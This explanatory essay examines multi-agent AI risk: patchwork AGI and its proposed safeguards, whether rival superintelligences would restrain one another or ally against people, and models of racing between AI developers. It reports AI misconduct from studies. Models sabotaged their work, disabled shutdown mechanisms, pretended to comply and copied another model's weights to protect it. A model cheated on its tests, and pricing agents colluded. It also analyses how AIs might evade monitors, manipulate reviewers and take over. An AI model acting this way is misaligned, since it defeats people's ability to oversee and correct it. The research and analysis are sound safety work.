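In Drexler's model, developers deliberately provide services and combine them. *Distributional AGI Safety*, which five researchers at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, focuses more on combinations that nobody planned. In its scenario, different companies build agents for different purposes, and the agents begin to hire one another, ask one another for advice and delegate tasks. The network as a whole may eventually have general intelligence, even though no single agent in it does. The researchers call this a patchwork AGI.

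"Distributional AGI Safety" gives the example of a financial report. One agent receives the request and asks a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures, a fourth runs code to analyse the trend, and the first writes the summary. If none of the four can do the whole job alone, only the group can produce the report.

The researchers expect such networks mainly because of cost. The best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates a market for specialists and for software that sends each job to the right one. Shared technical standards for how agents communicate make this easier. The network will stay sparse where connecting an agent to a business remains expensive, but if connecting agents becomes almost free, it could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

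General ability could therefore arrive gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when somebody introduces better software for dividing up the work. The patchwork might also include human experts hired for narrow jobs. The researchers would still count such a network as having general ability, as long as the AI agents set the objectives and coordinate the work.

Testing the agents one at a time could miss what they can do together. Suppose a task has four steps and there are four specialists, one for each step. Each specialist gets its own step right 95% of the time and each of the other steps right 30% of the time. An agent working alone completes the task with probability 0.95 × 0.3³, or about 3%. Working together, the four complete it with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

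The researchers would instead look for tasks that a network regularly solves and no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general intelligence. Monitors would track the hardest tasks that the best groups can do and how often new partnerships lead to new abilities. They would also map which agents communicate with each other, and watch for groups that settle into a permanent "intelligence core". Mapping these links is harder than mapping a human social network, because agents can be deleted, restarted and copied, and can act through others. A patchwork AGI may not arrive at a single moment, so the researchers would watch trends as well as thresholds.

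They propose four layers of safeguards, on the principle that if the layers fail for different reasons, one will often catch what another misses:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful behaviour difficult or unprofitable | Separation from the open internet, fees, deposits, automatic halts |
| Baseline agent safety | Admit only agents that meet minimum standards | Resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown, a sandbox for each agent |
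| Monitoring and oversight | Detect dangers that the rules did not foresee | Maps of interactions, simulated attacks, independent human overseers |
| Regulation | Provide authority from outside the market | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

The first layer gets the most detail. For example, agents might fill a shared database with copies of the same information, making searches slower and less accurate for everyone. The market could charge for each entry according to how much it repeats, so an agent submitting text that is 95% redundant would pay a high fee. An agent that wants a high-stakes job would first put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. If the number of transactions suddenly shot up, the market would slow the agents down or stop them.

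Networks also complicate familiar safeguards for single agents. Switching off an agent achieves little if it has already passed parts of its work to twenty others, so a shutdown has to reach every agent now doing that work. Monitors have to keep some of their thresholds secret and change them, because agents would learn to stay just below a fixed limit. When a group of agents causes harm and no member is fully responsible, the law could treat the group as one legal person, as it does with a company.

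The researchers argue that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because outsiders can see the messages and payments between agents but not a model's reasoning. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and records that nobody can alter would let investigators trace a harmful result back through the chain of agents.

All this assumes that the agents are inside the market. The researchers want to isolate the market from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. But they recognise that its economic value comes from affecting the real world, so every useful connection is also a possible leak. They propose that human reviewers approve outputs before these take effect, but admit that a capable network might manipulate the reviewers or send them more requests than they can read.

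The plan also needs a central authority to issue identities, collect fees and stop the market, and a world of many developers lacks one. The researchers warn that powerful people, or the network itself, might capture this authority and use the safeguards as weapons. They acknowledge that many of the measures do not yet fully exist.

### The forecasts in 2026

Drexler was right that AI would speed up its own development by having models help people and other models build the next model. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic did not depend on a single machine rewriting itself in secret.

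His expectation that the work would go to separate, specialised systems has held up much less well. The leading companies each sell a general model that can translate a letter, plan a route and write a program. The race car comparison failed because it left out development costs. Suppose a specialist costs $10 million to develop, so covering 1,000 tasks costs $10 billion. If a general model costs $1 billion, plus $1 million to adapt it to each task, the total is $2 billion. A small specialist may still be worth building for a task done billions of times, because it is cheaper to run.

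Some researchers still expect specialists to outperform a single general model. *Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single model trained on very different tasks must compromise between them, and that a system which sends each task to a specialist learns far more efficiently. In the paper's simplest comparison, the single model's error shrinks with the number of training examples N as N^(−1/D), where D measures the complexity of all the tasks together. The specialists' error shrinks as N^(−1/d), where d is the complexity of the hardest single task. If D is 20 and d is 5, halving the error takes about a million (2²⁰) times as many examples for the single model and 32 (2⁵) times as many for the specialists.

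The comparison favours the specialists because it assumes that they have a correct division of the tasks and almost perfect routing, and that the single model makes no use of any structure in the data. Large models do find such structure during training, as Ngo and Shah expected. Liao and colleagues also cite the programming tools Codex and Claude Code as early examples of the power of coordinated agents. But these tools run on general models, so their success is evidence for dividing up the work and little evidence about whether the agents should be specialists.

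Drexler also wrote that general agents "offer no compelling value" (p. 73), by which he meant agents that improve themselves and choose their own course. Most of what companies sell as agents still carries out tasks for a client, and in that sense these products are services. But the bounds on such services have become much looser. A translation service that works for two seconds has no use for extra computers, but by November 2026 the best models could finish software tasks that take a person about a week. An agent with a job that long might finish sooner with more machines, and it can't finish at all if somebody shuts it down halfway. Shah had noted this exception in 2019, writing that a bounded service would not seek power unless doing so helped before its time ran out.

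The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol reveals another gap in the argument. Optimization may remove abilities that don't improve a system's score, but cheating does improve it. A system trained on a narrow task with a flawed test can therefore learn to deceive its testers, even if it has no plans beyond the task.

Drexler hoped for a delay between powerful AI services and general agents, but that delay has mostly disappeared. A developer can ask a model one question and treat the answer as a service, or give the same model tools and a goal and let it work until it finishes. Dai's suspicion that connecting the parts would be easy has proved more accurate than Drexler's expectation that it would take breakthroughs. Defenders have powerful AI services, but they got them at about the same time as everyone else got agents.

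The patchwork forecast has a similar weakness. *Distributional AGI Safety* bases it partly on the observation that no single model comes close to the full range of human abilities, and says most models are limited to software tasks of under three hours. Single models have improved so quickly that one might reach general ability before any network of less capable agents does. The argument from cost still holds, because a model with general ability would be too expensive to use for every task.

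Companies also run general models in large teams, and the proposed test for a patchwork AGI could mislead when applied to them. A thousand copies of one model might do in a day what would take a single copy almost three years. Since one copy could do the task alone, the team would have no new ability by that test, although its speed could matter a great deal to a rival or an army.

A team of copies divides the work as Drexler imagined but lacks the diversity he relied on. If one model does the search, modelling and review in the drug example, its copies may share many blind spots despite having different instructions. The share of dangerous molecules that get through would then be between 1% and 10%. The drug company could fix this cheaply by giving the review to another developer's model. An AI company checking its own unreleased model has a harder choice, because an outside reviewer may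 have to see what the company most wants to hide from its competitors.

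## Whether several superintelligent systems would restrain one another

Many people hope that several superintelligent systems would restrain one another, much as a company that uses a rival's model to review its own relies on the two models not to conceal each other's faults. Firms and citizens don't need perfect values to behave tolerably well, because courts can punish them, honest trade usually pays better than theft, and their victims may retaliate. Many superintelligent systems of similar strength might each have the same reasons to behave.

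### Law without shared values

Robin Hanson argued for this in *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. About two dozen experts at a workshop had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, and Hanson thought they had missed the big picture. He argued that people who have to emigrate look for a country that wants their skills, sells what they like at low prices and protects them from theft and violence, rather than choosing by how its citizens answer surveys about values.

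Hanson reasoned that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be law-abiding and as capable as possible, because such robots make productive partners. Later, he expected, people will have few skills left to sell. Like someone choosing a country to retire to, they will mainly need the robots to respect their property. If the robots use the same law among themselves and with people, human savings should buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

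Commenters asked why the robots wouldn't exterminate everyone. In *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson replied that the rest of society could kill or enslave pensioners today but doesn't. Organising this would be difficult, and everyone who took part would have to fear that the next majority would target them. Pensioners also have friends, relatives and business partners who would warn them and resist. Hanson therefore wanted machine minds to live and work among people and to trade through the same institutions.

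A little arithmetic shows when the fear of being next is enough. Suppose people own a share h of all wealth, and a hundred equally strong AIs own the rest in equal parts. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it, each one's wealth rises from (1 − h)/100 to 1/100. But each now runs an extra risk, q, that the others will later take everything it has, which leaves it with (1 − q)/100 on average. The robbery is a bad deal for each AI only if

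q > h.

If people own 1% of everything, a 2% risk of losing its own property next is enough to deter an AI from taking theirs, but if they own 90%, the risk would have to exceed 90%. People own practically everything now, so this protection is weakest at the start, when the AIs have little property to lose, though that is also when the AIs are weakest.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi puts more weight on the damage to the economy. The other American states could easily defeat Alaska and take what its people own, but nobody would trust property rights afterwards. Assadi gives the example of Russia between 1918 and 1921, where economic activity collapsed after the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops.

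*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People and AIs could then make many small trades, so both sides would have more to lose from a fight. Salib and Goldstein don't consider this a complete solution. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Assadi noted that Salib and Goldstein envision AIs that still want to employ people, for example to maintain data centres. If robots can do that work more cheaply, trade in labour no longer protects anyone, and people have to rely on the AIs' respect for property.

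Whether AIs would respect the law depends on what stops majorities from robbing minorities today. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* points out that people are probably safe if the causes apply to institutions in general or to agents of any kind. If the causes include human traits such as empathy or conformism, the law may not hold among AIs. Hanson gives reasons of both kinds, since the difficulty of organising a robbery applies to any agent, while having friends among the victims applies only to some.

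### Whether several powers are safer than one

Goldstein also wrote a draft paper with the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini on what they call the polarity problem, or how likely one dominant AI is compared with several. They tentatively conclude that several would be safer. In their thought experiment, each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI defeats all others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome, whereas if a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be on people's side. People might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do, even when most of the AIs don't share their values.

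In the thought experiment, having many AIs instead of one makes the outcome nearly certain, but that outcome may be bad. Suppose there are a hundred AIs, each with an independent 10% chance of being friendly. If five friendly AIs are enough to protect people, the chance of having that many is about 98%. If it takes twenty, the chance is about 0.2%, far worse than the 10% chance with a single AI. But if all the developers use similar training methods, the AIs may be friendly or unfriendly together, and having a hundred of them would then help very little.

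Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could also die as bystanders in a long war between AIs. If such wars are likely enough, they write, it could be safer to gamble on a single superintelligence.

To estimate which outcome is more likely, they describe a race between an attack and a defence. The first AI wants to disable every potential rival permanently, and the second wants to protect itself in time. Their model has four durations:

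- Takeoff time (TT) is how long an AI needs, once it exists, to be free to pursue its goals and able to carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff.
- Attack time (AT) is how long the first AI then needs to plan and carry out its attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long the second AI needs, after its own takeoff, to protect itself.

The attack comes at TT + AT and the defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, so the first AI ends up alone if

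AT < LT + DT.

Suppose an attack takes thirty days to prepare, a defence takes fifteen, and the second AI starts ten days after the first. Its defence is ready five days before the attack, and both AIs survive. If it starts twenty-one days after the first, its defence is ready six days too late.

Bostrom's condition for a single winner is the special case where defence takes no time and attack takes as long as the last stretch of takeoff.

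Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model favours the attacker, since the defender has to make up for its late start. In their example, someone expects the defender to lag by months and attacks and defences to take days. Their illustrative figures then give at least a 92% chance of a single survivor. The result would be very different if attacks were slow to prepare and defences quick, so the model implies that people who want several powers should try to bring about those conditions.

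The simple version of the model has only two AIs and one round, and it assumes the AIs cannot settle their conflict by bargaining. That assumption fits poorly with the case for safety, which relies partly on people joining coalitions with AIs. If AIs can bargain with people, they can presumably bargain with one another.

### Bostrom's doubts about a balance of power

Bostrom thought social pressure could restrain an AI only where there is a balance of power (p. 131). Unless takeoff is slow by default, projects may have to synchronise their progress deliberately to create that balance (p. 132).

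For a sponsor, even a stable balance of power would be a poor substitute for control. An AI that cannot conquer the world still has some power, and may use it to make paperclips. Bostrom illustrated this with a variation on his billionaire example, in which she lets a random word generator choose her foundation's mission. The foundation is no threat to the species but is "surely a wasted opportunity". If ten sponsors each built an AI with arbitrary goals, a balance of power might keep all ten alive without giving any of them what they wanted.

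An AI might instead acquire human values by living among people, as children do. Bostrom thought this wouldn't work for some kinds of mind, because many agents have reason to prevent changes to their final goals (p. 132).

Bostrom also doubted that a balance would last, and described three ways a world of several powers could turn into a singleton (pp. 176–184). One is a second technological leap. Two projects might enter the first takeoff a few days apart and both emerge as superintelligent powers. If research then runs a thousand times faster than human research, a three-day lead equals about eight years of work at the human pace, and the next breakthrough could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. He added that this effect disappears if spying and imitation speed up as much as research does.

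The leader might also have less to fear from retaliation than any human government. If a counterattack destroyed nine tenths of a population of digital minds, the survivors could restore the rest from backups (pp. 177–178).

Superorganisms could have the same result more gradually. Their members would be perfectly loyal, so they would avoid the supervision and office politics that hold back large firms and states, and could grow much larger. According to Bostrom, building one requires only a partial solution to the control problem (p. 179). The developers must be able to give many agents the same goal, even if they can't choose which goal. A project could therefore fail to give its AI the intended values and still produce a perfectly united workforce.

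The powers might also unite by treaty, which could let them avoid wars and divide up resources in space. Bostrom described the obstacles (pp. 180–183). Each side has to check that the others comply, and lie detectors may not be enough, because a leader could order subordinates to cheat and then have her memory of the order erased. Enforcement is harder still, because an agency strong enough to overrule any signatory would itself be a singleton.

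The parties must also agree on how to divide the gains. If two people could earn a dollar together but each insists on sixty cents, they get nothing. Some AIs may be able to bind themselves irrevocably and prove it. The first to act could commit itself to rejecting any deal that gives it less than 99% of the gains, leaving the others to choose between 1% and nothing. If two AIs had made such commitments, neither could back down, and the result might be total war. Bostrom hoped that the parties would settle on some norm of fairness because each expected the others to.

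He thought such a treaty might come almost at once, but that one side might instead win a war, or the conflict might never end. He was fairly optimistic about superintelligent negotiators. They would have better odds than humans of designing an enforcement agency that served "all the parties that have a say in its construction" (p. 182), but people would benefit only if they were among those parties.

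### Bargains that leave people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that several superintelligent systems would not restrain one another. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says it is plausible that a single AI will dominate, but hard to predict. If there are several, they argue, the AIs could respect one another's property without respecting anyone else's, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs.

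This directly answers Hanson's argument from fear. In the arithmetic above, the risk q comes from the precedent that robbing people sets. If every AI draws a sharp line between AIs and humans, robbing people sets no such precedent, and q is close to zero. People have often drawn such lines. In 1884 and 1885, rival European powers met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming African territory, and they invited no African ruler.

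Yudkowsky and Soares also think AIs will have ways of building trust that people lack. One AI might inspect another's mind to check that it is honest, or redesign itself so that others can read it easily. Two AIs could supervise the building of a third that represents both. People could not take part, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a world where people still own most things to a city whose laws put mice in charge and require its human residents to obey. They say the mice would not stay in power, though nobody could predict when the humans would revolt.

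Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the plan of having AIs watch one another. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes the idea that AIs whose goals differ from ours probably differ from one another too, so developers can put them in situations where they gain by betraying each other. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to children governing a city of sociopaths by paying informers from a treasure chest, which works only until the sociopaths can take the chest. If the AIs' task is to help build a superintelligence that serves people, they have the most reason to conspire just before they finish it, because they will never get another chance afterwards.

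For AIs to ally with one another against people, several things must be true:

- They can reach an agreement without people, or an AI loyal to people, finding out.
- Each AI trusts the others to keep the bargain, and not to turn on it once people are out of the way.
- Each expects to gain more from the plot than from the best offer that people can credibly make.
- No AI that sides with people is strong enough to stop them.

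A plot among AIs gets harder to keep secret as the group grows. If each member has an independent 5% chance of informing on the rest, a plot among ten AIs has about a 60% chance of staying secret, and a plot among a hundred has less than a 1% chance. But copies of one model don't make independent decisions, so if one copy would keep quiet, the others probably would too.

How much an AI values a plot with other AIs depends on what it wants. Suppose the plot has even odds of success, and the AI would get a tenth of the world if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An AI that always wants more would inform on the others only for a sure reward worth more than a twentieth of the world. An AI that is content with a small fixed amount would accept a much smaller reward, because winning the gamble would give it nothing it values more. Bostrom expected agents of this second kind to prefer a sharing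 agreement to a winner-takes-all fight (p. 180).

The AI informer also has to believe that people will reward it as promised. Once people have a superintelligence of their own, they no longer need the informer, so it can judge their promise only by their record and their institutions. An AI that has won court cases against people has some reason to trust such a promise. This is a better argument for the legal rights Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs than the hope that AIs will go on needing human labour.

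Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is most convincing for AIs so far ahead of people that people have nothing to offer them and cannot check what they say. It is weaker for the first systems that are somewhat more capable than people. Those systems might not be able to verify one another's goals, and if they developed a reliable way to do so, people might be able to use it on them too. People would need to be able to check the method itself, which may be easier than designing a mind but is still not easy.

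### Experiments on conflict

Experiments with current language models give some evidence about both halves of the problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts failures between AI systems by the systems' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate or compete. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, although all could have done better. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate but people want them to compete, for example as sellers.

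Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely: private information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback between systems that adapt to one another, difficulty making credible commitments, goals or abilities that only the group has, and new security weaknesses. A balance of power among AIs is safe for people only if the AIs cooperate well enough to avoid conflict, but not so well that they collude to divide up what people own.

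Language-model agents have so far had trouble sharing resources without exhausting them. In GovSim, an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of these agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. An agent gains by taking more, but if they all take too much, the resource collapses. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource going only 54% of the time.

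In another study, AI agents ran eight imaginary nations. All five models tested escalated conflicts in some form, and arms races began even from neutral starting positions. These were simulations without real casualties, but the results count against the assumption that AIs will reach peaceful agreements simply because everyone would benefit.

### Experiments on price-fixing

Sellers can often earn more by keeping prices high together than by competing, even without talking to one another. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 for one week, after which both charge the competitive price permanently and each earn 6 a week. If each seller values next week's profit at δ times this week's, keeping the price high is worth 10/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth less when δ is above 5/9, so sufficiently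 patient sellers can sustain the high price through the threat of a price war alone.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises work by Fish and colleagues in which language model agents also charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. The agents often wrote that they wanted to avoid price wars, and small changes to their instructions changed prices a lot.

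Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how well collusion between AI sellers survives when the sellers differ. Their agents, based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, could see their own prices, sales and profits but not how demand worked. The researchers told some agents to maximise profit over a long period and others over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
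|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents, one a larger model than the other | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

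Several kinds of difference between the AIs weakened collusion, but a difference in ability did not. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. This is a problem for the hope that a weaker but trusted AI will keep watch over a stronger one. Differences in patience made cooperation harder, which is also a problem because the AIs would need to cooperate to keep a peace treaty as well as to collude.

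Collusion can also occur among five sellers. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce. The four largest, which together held 95% of the market, limited production, and average prices were 12% to 32% higher than they would be under ordinary competition. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that optimising the agents' instructions made collusion more stable, and that the collusion carried over to markets with different demand. Companies that tune their agents' instructions for profit could therefore strengthen collusion unintentionally.

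However, high prices do not prove that the agents have anything like an alliance. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether sellers would punish one that cut its price. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to charge less, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. For example, both agents might charge 1.81 until the researchers make one charge 1.63 in the copy. If the other then drops to 1.63 in the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, it is responding to the cut.

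They trained a small language model against different opponents and then had it play against a copy of itself. One training run of each kind gave these results, with 0 for the competitive level and 1 for a monopoly:

| Opponent during training | Price | Profit | Response to a price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 0.10 | None |
| A seller that copies the agent's last price | 1.17 | 0.96 | None |
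| A seller that cheats by undercutting | 1.16 | 0.96 | Matches it in full |

The last two agents charge almost the same price and earn the same profit. But the agent trained against a copycat has only learned not to cut its own price, and it does not punish competitors that undercut it. The agent trained against a cheater makes undercutting unprofitable. That result was fragile, since only four of nine training runs against the cheater produced an agent that enforced high prices.

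Models without special training rarely punished anyone, though GPT-5.2 on average matched a rival's price cut in full. Most of these models that wrote about price wars never started one, so what agents write about them is weak evidence of why prices stay high.

Keppo and colleagues argue that outcomes are what matter to regulators, because customers pay the higher price whatever the cause. That is reasonable for shoppers, but for a balance of power, the reason AIs cooperate matters a great deal. One AI that behaves differently can break an arrangement based only on habit, whereas people will find it much harder to win an AI over if the others punish defectors.

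### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, researchers tested whether a model would protect another AI from being shut down when nobody had asked it to. They told the model only about its past interactions with the other AI. Toback (2026) reports in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* that in one scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain instructed Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down the other AI.

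All eight models in the paper, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, sometimes protected another AI. They introduced deliberate errors into their work, disabled shutdown mechanisms, pretended to comply and copied the other model's weights elsewhere. They did this more often for an AI that had cooperated with them, at rates of up to 99% (typical rates were lower), but they also did it for one they recognised as uncooperative. The models were not protecting the other AI as part of a bargain, so a plan to set AIs against one another can fail even if they have nothing to gain from helping each other.

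Fortune (2026) reported several explanations from the researchers. The models may have learned from human writing that people protect one another, they may dislike harming any agent, or they may feel something like "AI solidarity". A model that dislikes harming any agent should also be reluctant to join a plot against people, but one that sides with other AIs might not be. A scenario in which the model can save either another AI or a person, but not both, would help distinguish these two explanations.

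There is also evidence that models don't treat one another as allies. The blogger Sean Goedecke discusses a case in which a model helped another instance after working out that this would benefit its own task. He concludes that current models don't cooperate by default and don't treat other instances' tasks as their own. A model that refuses to shut another one down may still not be inclined to help it with its work.

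### From small experiments to much stronger systems

These experiments show that AIs can work together against people's interests without a shared plan, an instruction or a secret channel. Developers therefore can't rule out collusion just by confirming that their models never agreed to it. But we can't use the numbers, such as the 22% price rise between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, to estimate how likely two superintelligent systems would be to conspire.

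A takeover also differs from a market in that it may happen only once. In the two-seller example, each seller keeps to the cartel agreement for the sake of next week's profits. With no next week, δ is zero and each seller does best to cheat. Unless AIs planning to seize power together could bind themselves in advance or verify one another's intentions, they would have the same problem at the last step, when each could gain by betraying the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends heavily on AIs having one of these abilities, which no pricing experiment tests.

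Some of the obstacles to collusion in these experiments may disappear as models improve. Keppo and colleagues found that a language model and a simpler algorithm failed to collude because the algorithm could not interpret the model's signals, but two advanced models can communicate in plain English. Tran and Yu found that their small models hardly ever tried the price war that would have deterred a cheater, so they never learned to wage one, even though it would have been profitable. A stronger model might work out the strategy without having to find it by trial and error. The same abilities would also help AIs keep agreements that people want kept, so greater capability doesn't settle whether a balance of power is good for people.

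Developers can learn more by repeating the same tests on each new generation of models, testing models from several companies together. But as with a single AI, good results become less informative once the models can recognise a test. Some models in the peer-preservation study complied only when they expected someone to be watching, and two AIs that planned to collude later would both have reason to compete honestly until then.

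## Competition, the cost of safety and proposals to merge projects

Testing several companies' models together takes time, and a company that waits for the results may fall behind one that doesn't. Bostrom noted this pressure in *Superintelligence* but left it out of his scheme of control methods. A year before the book came out, in *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) analysed mathematically how much safety competing teams would give up to build the first powerful AI, and what would make them give up less.

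### The 2013 race model

In the model, n teams compete. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is a success with probability s and otherwise a disaster.

Each team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

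μ measures how large differences in capability are relative to how far safety precautions set a team back. If μ = 1, taking every precaution sets a team back by as much as the whole gap between the best possible team and the worst. If μ = 4, a good team can take every precaution and still beat a weak, reckless one.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, not even its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, this has two effects:

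- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s, and letting a rival win is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the team gains εes/μ.
- If it wins, a disaster is more likely by ε. It wins with probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n.

Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which means es/μ = 1/n, or

s = μ/(en).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en) when μ is below en. When μ is at least en, no team benefits overall from cutting corners, so the chance is zero. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If e falls to 0.5 and μ stays at 1, the chance is 0% for two teams and 60% for five.

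The race leaves every team worse off. With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has a 0.2 chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If all five took every precaution, each could expect 0.2. But a team that then cut its own safety to 0.5 would win about 69% of the time and could expect 0.35, so the teams could not rely on an unenforced promise to take every precaution.

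If every team knows every team's capability, and the leader has safety s and a lead of Δ, the runner-up can win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Its expected utility is then about s − Δ instead of (1 − e)s, which is better when s is above Δ/e. The leader therefore lowers its safety to Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the winner has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 1:

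| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every case compared, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams also raises the risk, except when capability matters more and teams know only their own. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams cut corners and the winner among five teams is usually stronger than the winner among two. If every team's capability were public, the same change would raise the risk from 12% to 27%.

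Nobody can measure μ or e, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model has many teams, but only the winner's system can do harm or good. It also keeps the assumption that there is only one chance, even when the race is close.

In the model, any team can also make its AI completely safe by giving up enough speed. Bostrom's control problem is difficult because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, even by working slowly. Ending the race would only give developers time to look for a method.

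### Races with luck and more than one winner

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time when m = 1 and 99% of the time when m = 10.

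Information affects safety differently when luck helps decide who wins the race. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is usually larger, so public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. One of their examples is the Manhattan Project, which the Americans hurried partly because they didn't know how little progress Germany had made. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

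Other models change who gets the prize and who bears the risk. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share the income from an AI market in every round, in proportion to their speed. If ignoring safety makes one of two teams 1.5 times as fast, that team gets 60% of the income and the careful team still gets 40%. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a reckless team endangers only itself.

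A developer may ignore a catastrophic risk that everyone shares. If a company expects a rival to launch an equally dangerous system while it waits, a catastrophe is equally likely and equally bad whether or not the company waits. The risk then doesn't affect the company's decision, which depends only on the benefit of being first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its account of the race to AGI on this reasoning.

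The argument fails if holding back lowers the total risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that earn money throughout the race and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time.

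Suppose racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, while going only as fast as safety research allows makes them grow by 5%. If racing also carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, both firms do better by going slower when that risk is above 5%. At 4% they do better by racing, although the chance of a disaster within ten years is about one in three. The firms count only their own lost profits, so they can gain from a race that is far too dangerous for everyone else.

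Fudenberg and Koh found that firms race when the risk is low. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. Under pacing, the leader stops at a chosen point and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up, while the follower goes at full speed. For risks in between, either outcome is possible, and the firms pace only if each expects the other to hold back.

Hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. In the 2013 model, teams choose their level of safety only once, so they use what they learn about a rival to decide how much safety to cut. Firms that watch each other for years can also use this information to check whether the other is holding back, and start racing again if it isn't.

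Even here, the danger depends only on the more capable system, so a follower's carelessness does no harm until the follower takes the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the model so that the loser's precautions also affect the outcome, and found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows relative to the winner's. Precautions then resemble a public good, because everyone benefits from them and each side would prefer the other to take them. This extension is closer to a world where many developers release powerful systems.

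Projects that trail the leader may also be the most tempted to cut corners, and a rule that restrains only the leader would not cover them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, without knowing when the game would end, and those who fell behind turned to unsafe choices.

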